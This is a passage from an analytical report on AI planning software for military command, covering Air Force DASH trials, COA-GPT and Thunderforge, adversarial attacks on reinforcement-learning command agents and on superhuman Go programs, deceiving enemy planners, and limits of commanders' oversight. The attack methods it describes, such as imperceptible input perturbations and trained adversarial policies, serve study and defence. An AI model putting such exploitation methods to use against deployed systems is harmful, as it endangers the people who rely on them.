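In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies and an in-house team each had about two weeks to build software for one kind of decision that battle managers make. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, so their problems are smaller and quicker than planning a battalion's attack on a bridge.

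| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Match weapons to targets | Write plans with several steps |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | 10 plans in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes |
| Quality | Errors on par with people's | Errors on par with people's | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

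Henley (2025) describes the first experiment in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official account. Battle managers went through one scenario without help and then a similar one with the new tools. Practice from the first run may explain part of the gain in speed.

In DASH 2, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The department called the software's accuracy on par with human performance.

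Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments, was more cautious and said that not all the machine-made plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon assigned to a target in cloudy weather. The weapon appears to suit the target, so only someone who considers the weather will spot the mistake.

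Both descriptions can be true, because people's plans contain errors too. But if software makes errors at the same rate as people and produces 30 times as many options, it also produces 30 times as many bad ones. One vendor's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and officials said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. With 300 solutions to a problem, that fix would cut the number of invalid ones from about 90 to fewer than 30, though the improved figure is an estimate and not a test result.

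Published speed-ups for this experiment range from 16 to 400. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, gave the lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Claude's figures of 8 seconds against 16 minutes give a factor of 120. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reached 400 by also including the number of plans produced, ten against three. The two higher figures cover only the time to generate plans, and a battle manager still has to read them and pick one.

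Airmen told DefenseScoop that the tools in DASH 2 also ranked their solutions and often gave reasons for the order. Officials published validity for a vendor's recommendations as a whole, not by rank, which matters because a battle manager under pressure will mostly look at the top of the list. The invalid 30% do little harm at the bottom, but they may come first if the software scores the infrared weapon highly because it ignores clouds.

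### What the 97% leaves out

DASH 3 came closest to the kind of planning this report covers. Teams from six companies and the in-house team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best machine plans reached "97% viability and tactical validity". People typically took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, 48% of which passed.

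Henley doesn't give the number of plans. If the figures are rounded shares, the software's 97% requires at least 29 plans and the 48% for people requires at least 21. Even with those minimums, the usual 95% confidence intervals would be about 83% to 99% for the software and 28% to 68% for people, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But these intervals assume each plan is an independent test. A tool that writes 50 plans for one problem may repeat the same assumption in all of them, so the number of different problems matters more than the number of plans.

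The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% describes typical human performance. Officials published no scores for the other tools. If all six companies' tools had a true rate of 85% and each submitted 30 plans, the highest score would average about 93%, because of the same effect that inflates the top score among many plans. An air force can choose to buy just the best tool, but it should first test that tool again on new problems.

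In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund himself gave several reasons to discount the human score. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, gave the operators an hour, and kept them under stress. Most of the operators had experience mainly in air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The operators and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance, but the operators forgot or misremembered some of it.

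The company behind the winning tool had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. So the experiment compared software plus a team that prepared its data with operators who had no such team. In a real crisis, somebody would have to do this preparation before the tool could produce its plans in under a minute.

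Stress and unfamiliar problems are realistic conditions, and software that works well under them is useful, but it's unclear how much of the gap comes from memory. If a plan failed mainly because it relied on a missile that the briefing showed was out of range, a searchable table might have helped people almost as much as an AI planner did. Testing a third group of operators with the prepared data but no planner would have separated these explanations.

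A bigger problem is that the simulation in DASH 3 couldn't fully represent weather. Clouds had caused the DASH 2 error that Claude described. According to Henley, organisers added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools no longer made mistakes like the infrared one.

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who judged the plans' viability, what criteria they used, or whether they knew the source of each plan. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but a plan can be free of these and still be tactically unsound. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as 80% solutions that gave her a good starting point. Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards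 a plan that forces can execute.

The human scores are also hard to reconcile between experiments. In DASH 2, officials said software errors were on par with human errors, and the only validity rate they gave for a vendor was about 70%. If that vendor was typical, about 70% of the human plans were probably valid too, a far higher share than in DASH 3. The problems in DASH 3 were harder, which could explain the drop. If so, the size of the machine's lead depends heavily on which problems the organisers pick.

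### Which methods the trials tested

The Air Force didn't name the companies and described their methods only loosely. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack*, Osborn (2026) quotes officials who mention language models, agentic workflows (software in which AI models carry out several steps and call other programs), machine learning, and plain programming. "Machine learning" could include a policy network, but a two-week sprint leaves little time to develop one, since the German battalion planner needed 12 days for training alone, after its developers had built the simulator.

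The DASH trials therefore don't test policy and value networks as such. Neither the 97% score, which was for an undisclosed mixture of methods, nor the 70% is evidence about whether reinforcement learning works for planning.

Later experiments haven't cleared this up. The call for the July 2026 event, reproduced in *Call 02 DASH* (2026), invites many approaches to AI and automation. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a government-owned program, the "orchestrator", that runs competing companies' applications in one test environment. That would make fair comparison much easier, because every tool could receive the same problems and data.

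An earlier event in 2026, MASH, combined several kinds of decision. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way but that early trends again showed faster decisions.

### COA-GPT against reinforcement learning

COA-GPT offers a more direct comparison because Goecks and Waytowich disclosed their methods and tested it against trained agents. They used the TigerClaw scenario in *StarCraft II*. Their RL baselines were the agents that Waytowich and colleagues had trained on that scenario, some with a curriculum built from one human demonstration and some without it.

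COA-GPT needed no training on the scenario. Its prompt contained the mission, a description of the terrain, short extracts from doctrine, and the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, or a version of GPT-4 that also accepts images, then assigned each Blue unit one command. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times.

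Without human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT earned a higher average reward than every RL agent. The image version scored about the same as the RL agents at first and overtook them after a person commented on its plans. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert who had played the scenario 15 times. The strongest RL method needed 112,000 simulated battles, whereas COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds.

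But COA-GPT also lost more Blue units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this is because its orders couldn't be changed during the battle, while the RL agents and the human expert could adjust theirs throughout. Under TigerClaw's reward, getting one more unit across makes up for losing one. Red losses were similar for all the methods, so COA-GPT's lead must have come mostly from getting more units across. A commander who cared more about casualties than about crossings might have ranked the methods the other way round.

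The 50 runs per version also provide less information than 50 independent runs would. *StarCraft II* is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan give similar results, and the average depends largely on the five plans. The enemy followed a simple script, moving to fixed positions at the crossings and firing at anything in range. Few staffs know the enemy's exact positions, and this information suits a planner that gives all its orders at the start.

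The results with human feedback also need some caution. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments each time. The first told the system to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and the second told it to split most of the force into two groups and send them towards the enemy artillery. A person supplied these tactical ideas, so the improvement shows that the language model could follow good advice, but not that it could have found the ideas alone.

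Goecks and Waytowich say that COA-GPT can adapt to new terrain and forces without retraining. This is plausible for a language model and would be its greatest practical advantage, but they tested it only on TigerClaw and leave other scenarios to future work. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, because the GPT-4 models are several generations old and the RL agents used an algorithm that was already old in 2024.

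COA-GPT has since moved from the game to a field exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6, the US Army's largest experiment, held at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the system as a research testbed built on generative AI, with parts that researchers can swap. Leaders can show their intent by drawing on a shared map, which addresses a weakness of typed instructions. The article says the platform could shorten planning from hours or days to seconds. It reports no measurements of speed or plan quality from the exercise, so soldiers' use of the system there is evidence of the Army's interest more than of the system's performance.

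### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is a planning system for much larger headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system combines Scale AI's software agents, Microsoft's language-model technology and Lattice, a software platform from the defence company Anduril. The unit also promised AI-driven simulations and wargames between agents. That May, an official at US Indo-Pacific Command told Defense One (2025) that the command was about to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

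The language models are the part of Thunderforge that staffs could use soonest. An article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* called the project early-stage and said the system would "ultimately" link to military simulations. In January 2026, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, by two Scale AI employees (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), still said that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test assumptions and courses of action. The company was describing a plan that it has an interest in selling.

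The main performance claim in Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* is that strategic and operational planning time can be cut by 36%. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary from October, makes a narrower claim, that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. It attributes the test to an unnamed leading defence research organisation.

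Mission analysis is only the second of the seven steps in the Army's planning process. If it takes a quarter of the total time, cutting it by 36% saves 9% overall. Mission analysis also comes before anyone writes a course of action, so even a sound result would not show whether Thunderforge produces or ranks plans well. The use of control groups is a good sign, but the 36% remains a vendor's claim until the testing organisation publishes its name, its sample and its method of judging quality.

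### Language models and trained networks in 2026

Other recent projects also favour language models and agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that it is meant to give commanders structured options within seconds, but that rigorous testing is still to come.

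Five students and instructors at the US Army's staff college built an AI wargame in a little over a week, and 32 students used written prompts to test courses of action in it. DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* reports that they completed nine turns in a day, compared with about two in a wargame with dice. More turns give a staff more chances to find a weakness in its plan, but they don't show whether the outcomes were realistic. The tool also produced a page and a half of fluent text about each turn, which could make a wrong outcome more convincing.

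The Air Force's WarMatrix is based on simulation instead. Air Combat Command describes it as a wargaming system that uses AI to speed up analysis and physics-based models to help people decide outcomes. These models seem a sounder basis for comparing plans, because an analyst can inspect them and change an assumption.

Public descriptions of these projects mention language models, agents and simulations far more often than trained policy or value networks. Such networks may still be present, since Thunderforge's agents can use a range of models, several of the descriptions are vague, and classified systems may differ. But the public evidence for RL planners still comes mainly from research prototypes, such as the German battalion planner, the Swiss air-combat work and AGAMOTTO, whose squads avoided fighting. At the US Army Research Laboratory, the researchers who had trained agents for TigerClaw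 later built COA-GPT.

The shift has practical causes. A staff can describe a new mission to a language model in an afternoon, while an RL agent may need a new simulation, a new reward and days of training. Officers can also read the model's plan and ask for changes. These advantages don't show that language models choose better plans. A fair test would give current versions of both kinds of planner the same unfamiliar missions and information. Judges would assess the plans without knowing which system wrote each one, and a capable human opponent would then play against them.

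The two approaches may eventually be combined. Thunderforge's proposed overnight simulations would be too slow for a battle manager who has a minute to decide, but a value network trained on them could give a rough estimate immediately.

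## Unfamiliar situations and deliberate deception

A value network would give a battle manager an estimate just as quickly for a battle unlike any in its training as for a familiar one. The quality of the estimate for an unfamiliar battle depends on how the situation arose. Accuracy on familiar cases is performance in situations like those in the system's training. Generalisation is performance in new kinds of situation that nobody chose in order to make the system fail, such as a battle at another river or in a wetter month. Robustness is performance against an opponent who looks for situations in which the system fails.

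A planner for the bridge could be accurate without being general or robust. Suppose its value network predicts the winner in 95% of new simulated battles at the usual river level, but in only 70% after a week of rain. It generalises poorly to high water because few training battles included it. Even at the usual river level, the network may misjudge one rare kind of battle, in which the enemy leaves the near bank empty. If such battles make up one in a thousand, they lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would be hard to detect in a test. A calibration test could miss them too, since it also averages over many battles. But an enemy commander who learns of the error can empty the near bank every time, so that every battle is of the kind the network misjudges.

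### What each component does outside its training data

As discussed earlier, a cloned policy's compounding errors cause distribution shift. Once the system is in use, weather, new weapons and the enemy also cause it, and it affects each component differently.

A policy network tends to propose its usual actions even in unfamiliar situations. The softmax always spreads a total probability of 1 over the available actions, and none of its outputs indicates that a situation is unfamiliar. For example, a network might be trained on battles with at most 20 enemy vehicles at the river. With 20, its raw scores are 3 for the ford, 0.5 for the road and 0 for waiting, which gives the ford a probability of 0.88. If the scores grow in proportion to the number of vehicles, a report of 40 doubles them and raises the ford's probability to 0.99, even though no officer in the records ever faced that situation.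 Real networks are less regular than this, but ordinary training does not prevent their confidence from rising in unfamiliar situations.

A value network extrapolates in situations outside its training data. Suppose the ford was between 20 and 60 centimetres deep in the training battles, and the attack's success rate fell steadily from 80% to 60% as the depth increased. A network that continues this line will predict 30% at 1.2 metres, but the true figure is zero if the vehicles can't cross water that deep. The staff sees the 30% in the same format as a prediction backed by thousands of battles.

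Search makes this worse through the optimiser's curse. On a day when fog grounds the helicopters and the road plan has an accurate estimate of 25%, the search will recommend the flooded ford because the network wrongly estimates it at 30%. Extra search passes don't help if the same network does the evaluation at the end of every pass. Simulating the full battle would expose the mistake, but only if the simulation has a rule about deep water.

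### Disturbed inputs to command agents

The software can also receive wrong data in a familiar battle. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, a 2024 study by Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, measured how much harm this can do. The researchers used TigerClaw, where the Blue force attacks, and a map of Fort Irwin, where it defends. They trained agents with PPO for about 134,000 battles and with A3C, an older algorithm, for about 376,000. They then tested the agents over 100 battles, altering the data the agents received by amounts meant to be too small for a human inspector to notice.

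In most cases the median reward fell steeply, even with very small changes. The study shows the rewards only in charts. In the TigerClaw scenario, Blue's aviation, which the researchers consider crucial to winning, ended with 2% of its health, while Red's ended with 77%. The agent sent units to parts of the map with no Red troops, and some units moved back and forth around one spot.

On the Fort Irwin map, Blue retreated from Red's advancing force instead of attacking it as before. Blue's losses rose only a little, but far more of Red's strength survived, so judging the agent by Blue's casualties alone would have missed most of the harm.

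One agent, the A3C agent on TigerClaw, was hardly affected, but it also scored well below the PPO agent when nothing disturbed it. To find out whether the algorithm was responsible, the researchers stopped training a PPO agent after 1 million steps, instead of the usual 40 million or so, and it proved about as hard to disturb. Small changes to the input rarely changed what either weak agent did. This kind of robustness isn't useful. A planner that recommends the road whatever the reports say can't be misled about the ford, so a claim of robustness means little without a score for ordinary performance.

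The study assumes an attacker who fully knows the network and can alter its inputs, which is a strong assumption for a guarded command system. The researchers also designed the changes to do harm, so the losses are probably much larger than ordinary sensor errors of the same size would cause.

### Trained opponents against superhuman Go programs

An opponent may be able to defeat a system without tampering with its data. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train it. These programs could only place stones or pass, like any other player. They won over 97% of games against KataGo at a setting the researchers judge much stronger than the best human players,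 and 72% when it ran 10 million search iterations per move.

KataGo beats professionals and the trained opponents beat KataGo, but amateurs beat the trained opponents, so Go players can't all be ranked on a single scale of strength. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Idealised self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but KataGo's actual training left a large exploitable weakness. An army that tests its planner only against competent officers could miss a similar weakness.

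The weakness is that KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that a simple rule for judging whether a group will survive works in more than 99.9% of cases, so training does little to replace it with a correct one. The developer was more than 70% confident that this, together with a shortage of examples, was the main cause of the weakness. If so, KataGo is a real case of high accuracy without generalisation.

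KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds in which an opponent looked for a new weakness and the program then trained against that opponent. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which has a different internal structure. The defences worked well against opponents from earlier rounds, so the researchers trained new opponents.

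| Defended program | Search passes per move | Games won by a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions added, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, first new opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, second new opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. Each row used an opponent trained for that program, so the table doesn't rank the defences, but it does show that none of them withstood attack.

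The defences did have some value. The opponent that won 81% of games at 512 passes won only 4% at 4,096. That opponent had taken under 5% of the computing used for the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed opponent took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding opponents to train against took 18 times as much computing as the defence did.

The vision transformer's defeat is evidence against KataGo's older type of network being the cause, but a shortage of training examples is still a plausible one. According to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond the Board*, ring positions are so rare in self-play that the network is left with many flaws in handling them, and each trained opponent settles on one or two. That would explain why fixing one flaw left others.

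In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, also beat KataGo by two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had a two-stone handicap in his favor in each game and won the last by playing calmly for territory. Some analysts had thought a top human might need six stones, so KataGo's lead may be smaller than they believed. But the match isn't comparable to KataGo's defeats by trained opponents, which play badly and received no handicap.

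Similar weaknesses appear in other games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests self-play agents, most of them in small poker games, against an opponent that can take away some of their options. When the opponent chose which options to remove, the harm was about 2.2 times as great as from random removal in a game with 50 situations, and about 4.8 times as great in a game with 5,531. More training did not restore the agents' performance. Armies often take away each other's options by mining a ford or destroying a bridge. The games tested are tiny, so the ratios can't be applied to a battalion, but it is a bad sign that the harm from a well-chosen removal, relative to a random one, grew with the size of the game.

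### Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

If software can't be right in every situation, it might at least warn the staff when its predictions are unreliable. Comparing several separately trained value networks, which helps to check a ranking, can also supply this warning. For the ford at its usual level, five networks might predict success rates of 62%, 60%, 64%, 61% and 63%. At high water they might predict 20%, 85%, 55%, 90% and 40%. The standard deviation rises from under 2 points to about 30, but a display that gives only the average would hide this because the averages are close, at 62% and 58%.

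Disagreement among networks is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because networks trained on the same battles can make the same mistakes. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a self-described experienced player, says that all current neural-network Go programs badly misjudge the same final positions and differ mainly in their choices among nearly equal moves. One player's observation isn't a test of whether disagreement detects errors, but it fits the vision transformer's defeat and suggests that five copies of KataGo would have been wrong together. Networks trained in different simulations, or partly on exercise records, would be more likely to disagree when they should.

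A second method compares the situation itself with the training data and raises an alarm if it is too different from every example there. Its usefulness depends on how rare unfamiliar situations are. If 20 in every 1,000 are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise 68 alarms, only 19 of them real. Staff who have to check 49 false alarms for every 19 real ones may soon stop checking. The detector can also miss a new combination of ordinary features, such as a normal river level, a normal enemy and a normal hour that never occurred together in training.

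Deliberate disturbance is even harder to detect, since the attacker wants the input to look normal. The Purdue and Army study recommends detectors that developers could add to existing agents, but it didn't test any. Developers would have to measure a detector's catch rate and false alarms on inputs designed to evade it, because a test on random noise would overstate its performance.

Sudden swings in the prediction can also be a warning. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for the KataGo research, describes a game that KataGo lost, in which its predicted chance of winning was below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% again at move 272. A decisive capture followed on the next turn. A staff that saw a plan's score jump like this after trivial changes would have good reason to distrust the score. In a battle, though, a warning this late might come after the lead company has already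 entered the river.

### Imitated policies against a strategic enemy

Policies that copy experts have a weakness of their own, which exists even when the copy is perfect. *Matching Multiple Experts* analyses games in which several players follow policies learned from demonstrations, and asks how much one of them could gain by doing something else. It measures this by the Nash gap:

NashGap(π) = max over players i of [V_i(best response to the others) − V_i(π)]

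V_i(π) is player i's expected return when all players follow the learned policies, and the first term is the most that player i could get while the others keep their learned policies. A gap of zero means nobody can exploit the policies.

The theory assumes that the experts already play an equilibrium. The gap is zero if their records cover every possible situation and the copy takes each action in each situation exactly as often as they did. But if the experts never entered some situations, the gap can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), even when the copy matches the records exactly. When each step's reward is between −1 and 1, no gap can exceed 2/(1 − γ), so this growth is the worst possible up to a constant factor.

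Some situations may be missing from the records because the experts were good. For example, the defenders in a set of exercises might never counterattack across the ford because they know that the attackers' third company would cut them off. The records would then contain neither the counterattack nor the third company's response. A clone trained on them learns where to put the third company but not how to use it against a counterattack. An enemy who suspects this can safely counterattack across the ford.

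The paper also finds a condition under which good imitation is enough. Each expert's strategy must be dominant, meaning that it is the player's best choice whatever the others do. The gap is then limited by

NashGap(π) ≤ 2nε / (1 − γ)²

Here n is the number of players and ε is the cloning error, which measures how far the clone's action probabilities are from the experts' in situations the experts visited. With two players and γ at 0.95, the limit is 1.6 out of a possible 40 when ε is 0.001, and 16 when ε is 0.01.

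Battles rarely meet this condition. In the earlier comparison of plans A and B, plan A was better against the expected enemy reaction and plan B against the other, so neither was dominant. For such games the paper adds a term δ(ε) to the numerator, which reflects how far a player's best response can shift when the others' behaviour changes slightly:

NashGap(π) ≤ [2nε + δ(ε)] / (1 − γ)²

Training methods that encourage varied actions should keep δ small, and the paper argues that common ones do. In some games, however, even the slightest error raises δ to its maximum, and the limit is then uninformative.

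It is also hard to estimate the danger from the cloning error. The paper proves that, even when all the rules of the game are known, computing the smallest gap compatible with a given cloning error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, a problem with no known fast general solution. These are worst-case results about constructed games, and they don't show that a particular cloned planner is easy to exploit. But they do mean that a planner with a low error on officers' records may still be vulnerable to an enemy who behaves differently from the one in those records.

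### Deception and the defences against it

A natural flood has nothing to do with the planner's weaknesses, but an enemy commander might flood the river because the planner handles high water badly. Deception is ordinary military practice, and the ford plan itself includes a feint along the road, so an army has good reason to try to mislead the other side's software as well as its officers.

People fall for deception too, but deceiving software could be more worthwhile for two reasons. An enemy who has a copy can test deceptions on it thousands of times without risk, which isn't possible with a particular human commander. A weakness that works once should also work against every headquarters that uses the same version. Exploiting a planner in war is probably much harder than exploiting KataGo, though the potential gain is also larger. The Go opponents could see the whole board and chose every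 second move, whereas an enemy at the bridge can't place the battalion's companies, may not know what its sensors have reported, and can't be sure that its commander will follow the software's advice.

One reply is to randomise. Here are invented success rates for two of the bridge plans, depending on what the enemy reserve does.

| | Reserve moves to the ford | Reserve stays by the road |
|---|---|---|
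| Ford plan | 40% | 80% |
| Road plan | 80% | 30% |

If the enemy can predict the software's choice, the ford plan succeeds 40% of the time and the road plan 30%. If the battalion instead chooses at random, taking the ford with probability 5/9, it succeeds about 58% of the time whatever the reserve does. Randomizing hides the choice but does not correct errors in the estimated success rates. If the ford plan actually succeeds against the reserve 10% of the time instead of 40%, an enemy who knows this can hold the same random strategy to about 41%. Commanders may also find it hard to justify an attack chosen at random.

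Training methods that aim for an equilibrium produce such mixtures automatically. Tseng and colleagues consider these methods promising and cite DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. However, an equilibrium offers protection only within the modelled game. Neural fictitious self-play, one of the algorithms in *When Actions Disappear*, is designed to approach an equilibrium, but its agents were still brittle once the opponent could remove options.

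Training against many different opponents addresses both predictability and blind spots, and AlphaStar's league was an early example. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that varies the opponent and the environment together. This seems right for the bridge, where an enemy reserve that is harmless at low water may be decisive at high water. The paper also describes MADRID, which searches for settings in which a finished policy fails, without training a new opponent each time. Searches of this kind could reduce the heavy computation that was the bottleneck in the nine rounds in Go.

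*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose tests include *StarCraft II*, found that simply retraining agents against hostile ones gave poor protection. A more elaborate method worked under three conditions, none of which a battalion can count on: one defender faced one attacker, their aims were directly opposed, and the developers already knew the attacker.

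Keeping the model secret protects it more than computer security researchers might expect, but not completely. The opponent originally trained to beat KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer, a program it had not trained against, at 512 search passes. Once it had trained against that program, it won 78%, even at 65,536 passes. But because this opponent loses to amateurs, even a 2.5% win rate shows that the weakness carried over. Wang and colleagues also report that human experts learned the method and used it by hand to beat several superhuman programs. An enemy could study another planner built from the same published algorithms and a similar simulator, and look for weaknesses that the two planners share.

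Secrecy also keeps out independent testers who might find the weakness first. An army can limit the damage from a stolen copy by replacing its model often, since the Go attacks relied on an opponent that did not change. Each replacement needs its own tests, because retraining can introduce new weaknesses while fixing old ones.

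## Human oversight: what a commander can check

When an army often replaces its planning model, its officers have little time to learn where each version fails, yet they still have to decide whether to follow it. Armed forces usually describe this role in terms of a loop. Thomas Simpson gives the standard definitions in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. A person is in the loop if the system needs explicit permission before it engages a target, on the loop if the person only watches and can intervene, and off the loop if the system acts without permission or supervision. Planning software keeps the commander in the loop, because nothing happens until the commander gives an order.

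Being in the loop doesn't guarantee much control. Simpson imagines a ship's defence system that must hit 1,000 targets in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator authorises every shot and can't judge any of them. It therefore makes more sense to define oversight by what the person is able to do:

- see the assumptions behind a plan, such as the depth of the ford
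- test the plan by changing those assumptions or by having someone argue the enemy's side
- reject the plan while there is still time to carry out another
- answer for the choice afterwards, which requires having understood it well enough to choose differently

A commander whose battalion has to move in ten minutes may manage the first of these and nothing else.

### Three plans out of thousands

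Each vendor's software in the second DASH experiment produced about 6,000 plans in an hour. If 30% were invalid, as with one vendor's recommendations, reviewers would have to catch 1,800. An officer who spent two minutes on each plan would need 200 hours to read them all. Reviewers who caught 95% of the invalid plans would still miss 90.

No commander will read 6,000 plans, so the software might display only the three it ranks highest. Cutting 6,000 plans to three takes about 11 halvings, and choosing one of the three takes about one and a half more, so by this crude measure most of the selection happens in the software before the commander sees anything. Many of those cuts only remove nonsensical plans, but others depend on a cut-off or a weight that somebody chose. If the software drops every plan with a predicted success rate below 55%, and the value network predicts 52% for the helicopter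 plan when the true figure is 62%, the commander will approve one of the remaining plans without knowing that the helicopter plan existed.

An officer can approve a recommendation without having real control over the decision. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft describes this problem in targeting, where the approving officer ratifies a recommendation whose premises the officer can't inspect. The wording of the display also matters. Wood and colleagues warn that framing effects can undermine careful judgement. A commander may well respond more favourably to a plan with a "62% chance of success" than to the same plan with a "38% chance of failure".

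Human staffs also filter plans, sometimes dishonestly, but a commander can ask a staff officer what else the staff considered and why they dropped it. Software can make the same information available if it stores each rejected plan with the reason for its rejection. The staff can then read a random sample of the rejected plans. If they read 60 and find none worth showing to the commander, they can be 95% confident that such plans make up less than 5% of those rejected. With 6,000 rejected plans, 5% is 300, so this check would expose a badly chosen cut-off but could easily miss one excellent plan.

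### The argument from unpredictable brilliance

Simpson's main example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a person would have played it, and the expert commentators were shocked. Later commentary credited the move with winning the game. Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects planning software to show it as well. The software might, for example, send a tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry on foot, because it estimates that few enemy infantry are there and that speed will decide who holds a bridge. His argument has roughly these steps:

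1. The greatest advantage of AI planners lies in good plans that people would not have found.
2. Such plans break the principles by which officers judge plans, so officers can't easily tell them from bad ones.
3. A commander must therefore either defer to the software or give up its greatest advantage.

Simpson argues that if a commander uses the software as directed and a plan fails, the blame falls mainly on the people or institutions that authorised the software, and sometimes on nobody. The commander likewise gets less of the credit if the plan succeeds. Simpson also argues that commanders have a duty to follow the software's plans if these are known to achieve the mission at less risk. His reason is that patients may accept a worse medical treatment because they want to understand it, but soldiers under orders have no such choice, so their commander must not put them at greater risk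 for the sake of a plan that is easier to explain.

The first premise lacks evidence outside games. Go has exact rules, but a combat simulation can have faults, and a surprising plan may only exploit one of them, as with the OpSim agent's tanks on impassable terrain. Move 37 is also a selected example, because people remember it only since AlphaGo won. Public trials of military planning systems have reported speed and viability, but none has reported a plan that officers thought was bad but that proved better than their own.

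Simpson considers the objection that commanders would have practised with the software and would know its track record. He accepts that this reduces the need for trust but not that it removes it, because exercises don't include the real enemy and both sides change their methods during a war. A good overall record may also hide a poor record on surprising plans, and the optimiser's curse is a reason to expect this. Suppose 90% of the software's recommendations are ordinary and 90% of those are good, while only half of the surprising ones are. Then 86% of all its recommendations are good, and a commander who relies on that figure will trust the surprising plans far too much.

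This weakens the duty to comply. Simpson himself says that nobody can know beforehand whether a surprising plan is better than a human one, and nobody can find out afterwards because the alternative is never tried. The duty would have to rest on the software's general reliability, and an army is unlikely to have much evidence of how reliable its surprising plans are against a real enemy. Simpson also expects that once commanders have confirmed that the software suits the situation, they will have little left to do but accept its advice. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* instead predicts that AI will increase the need for people to decide which data to collect and which predictions to make, because military problems are usually ambiguous and short of reliable data.

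### When checking is easier than inventing

Checking an answer often takes less effort than finding one, as with a completed crossword. If this holds for plans, officers could judge a plan they would never have thought of, and Simpson's second premise would be wrong. Suppose the software proposes moving tanks along a disused railway embankment. Engineers can check whether the embankment can bear their weight, and the staff can quickly work out whether there is enough fuel and the artillery can reach.

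Checking also works when a surprising plan rests on one doubtful fact. Suppose the tank attack succeeds 85% of the time if there is no infantry in the town and 15% of the time if there is. The software estimates a 90% chance that there is none, so it gives the plan a 78% chance of success. Officers who consider the two cases equally likely give it 50%. The estimates differ only because of the infantry, so the commander can send scouts and make the attack depend on their report. The third step of the argument leaves out this option between deferring and refusing.

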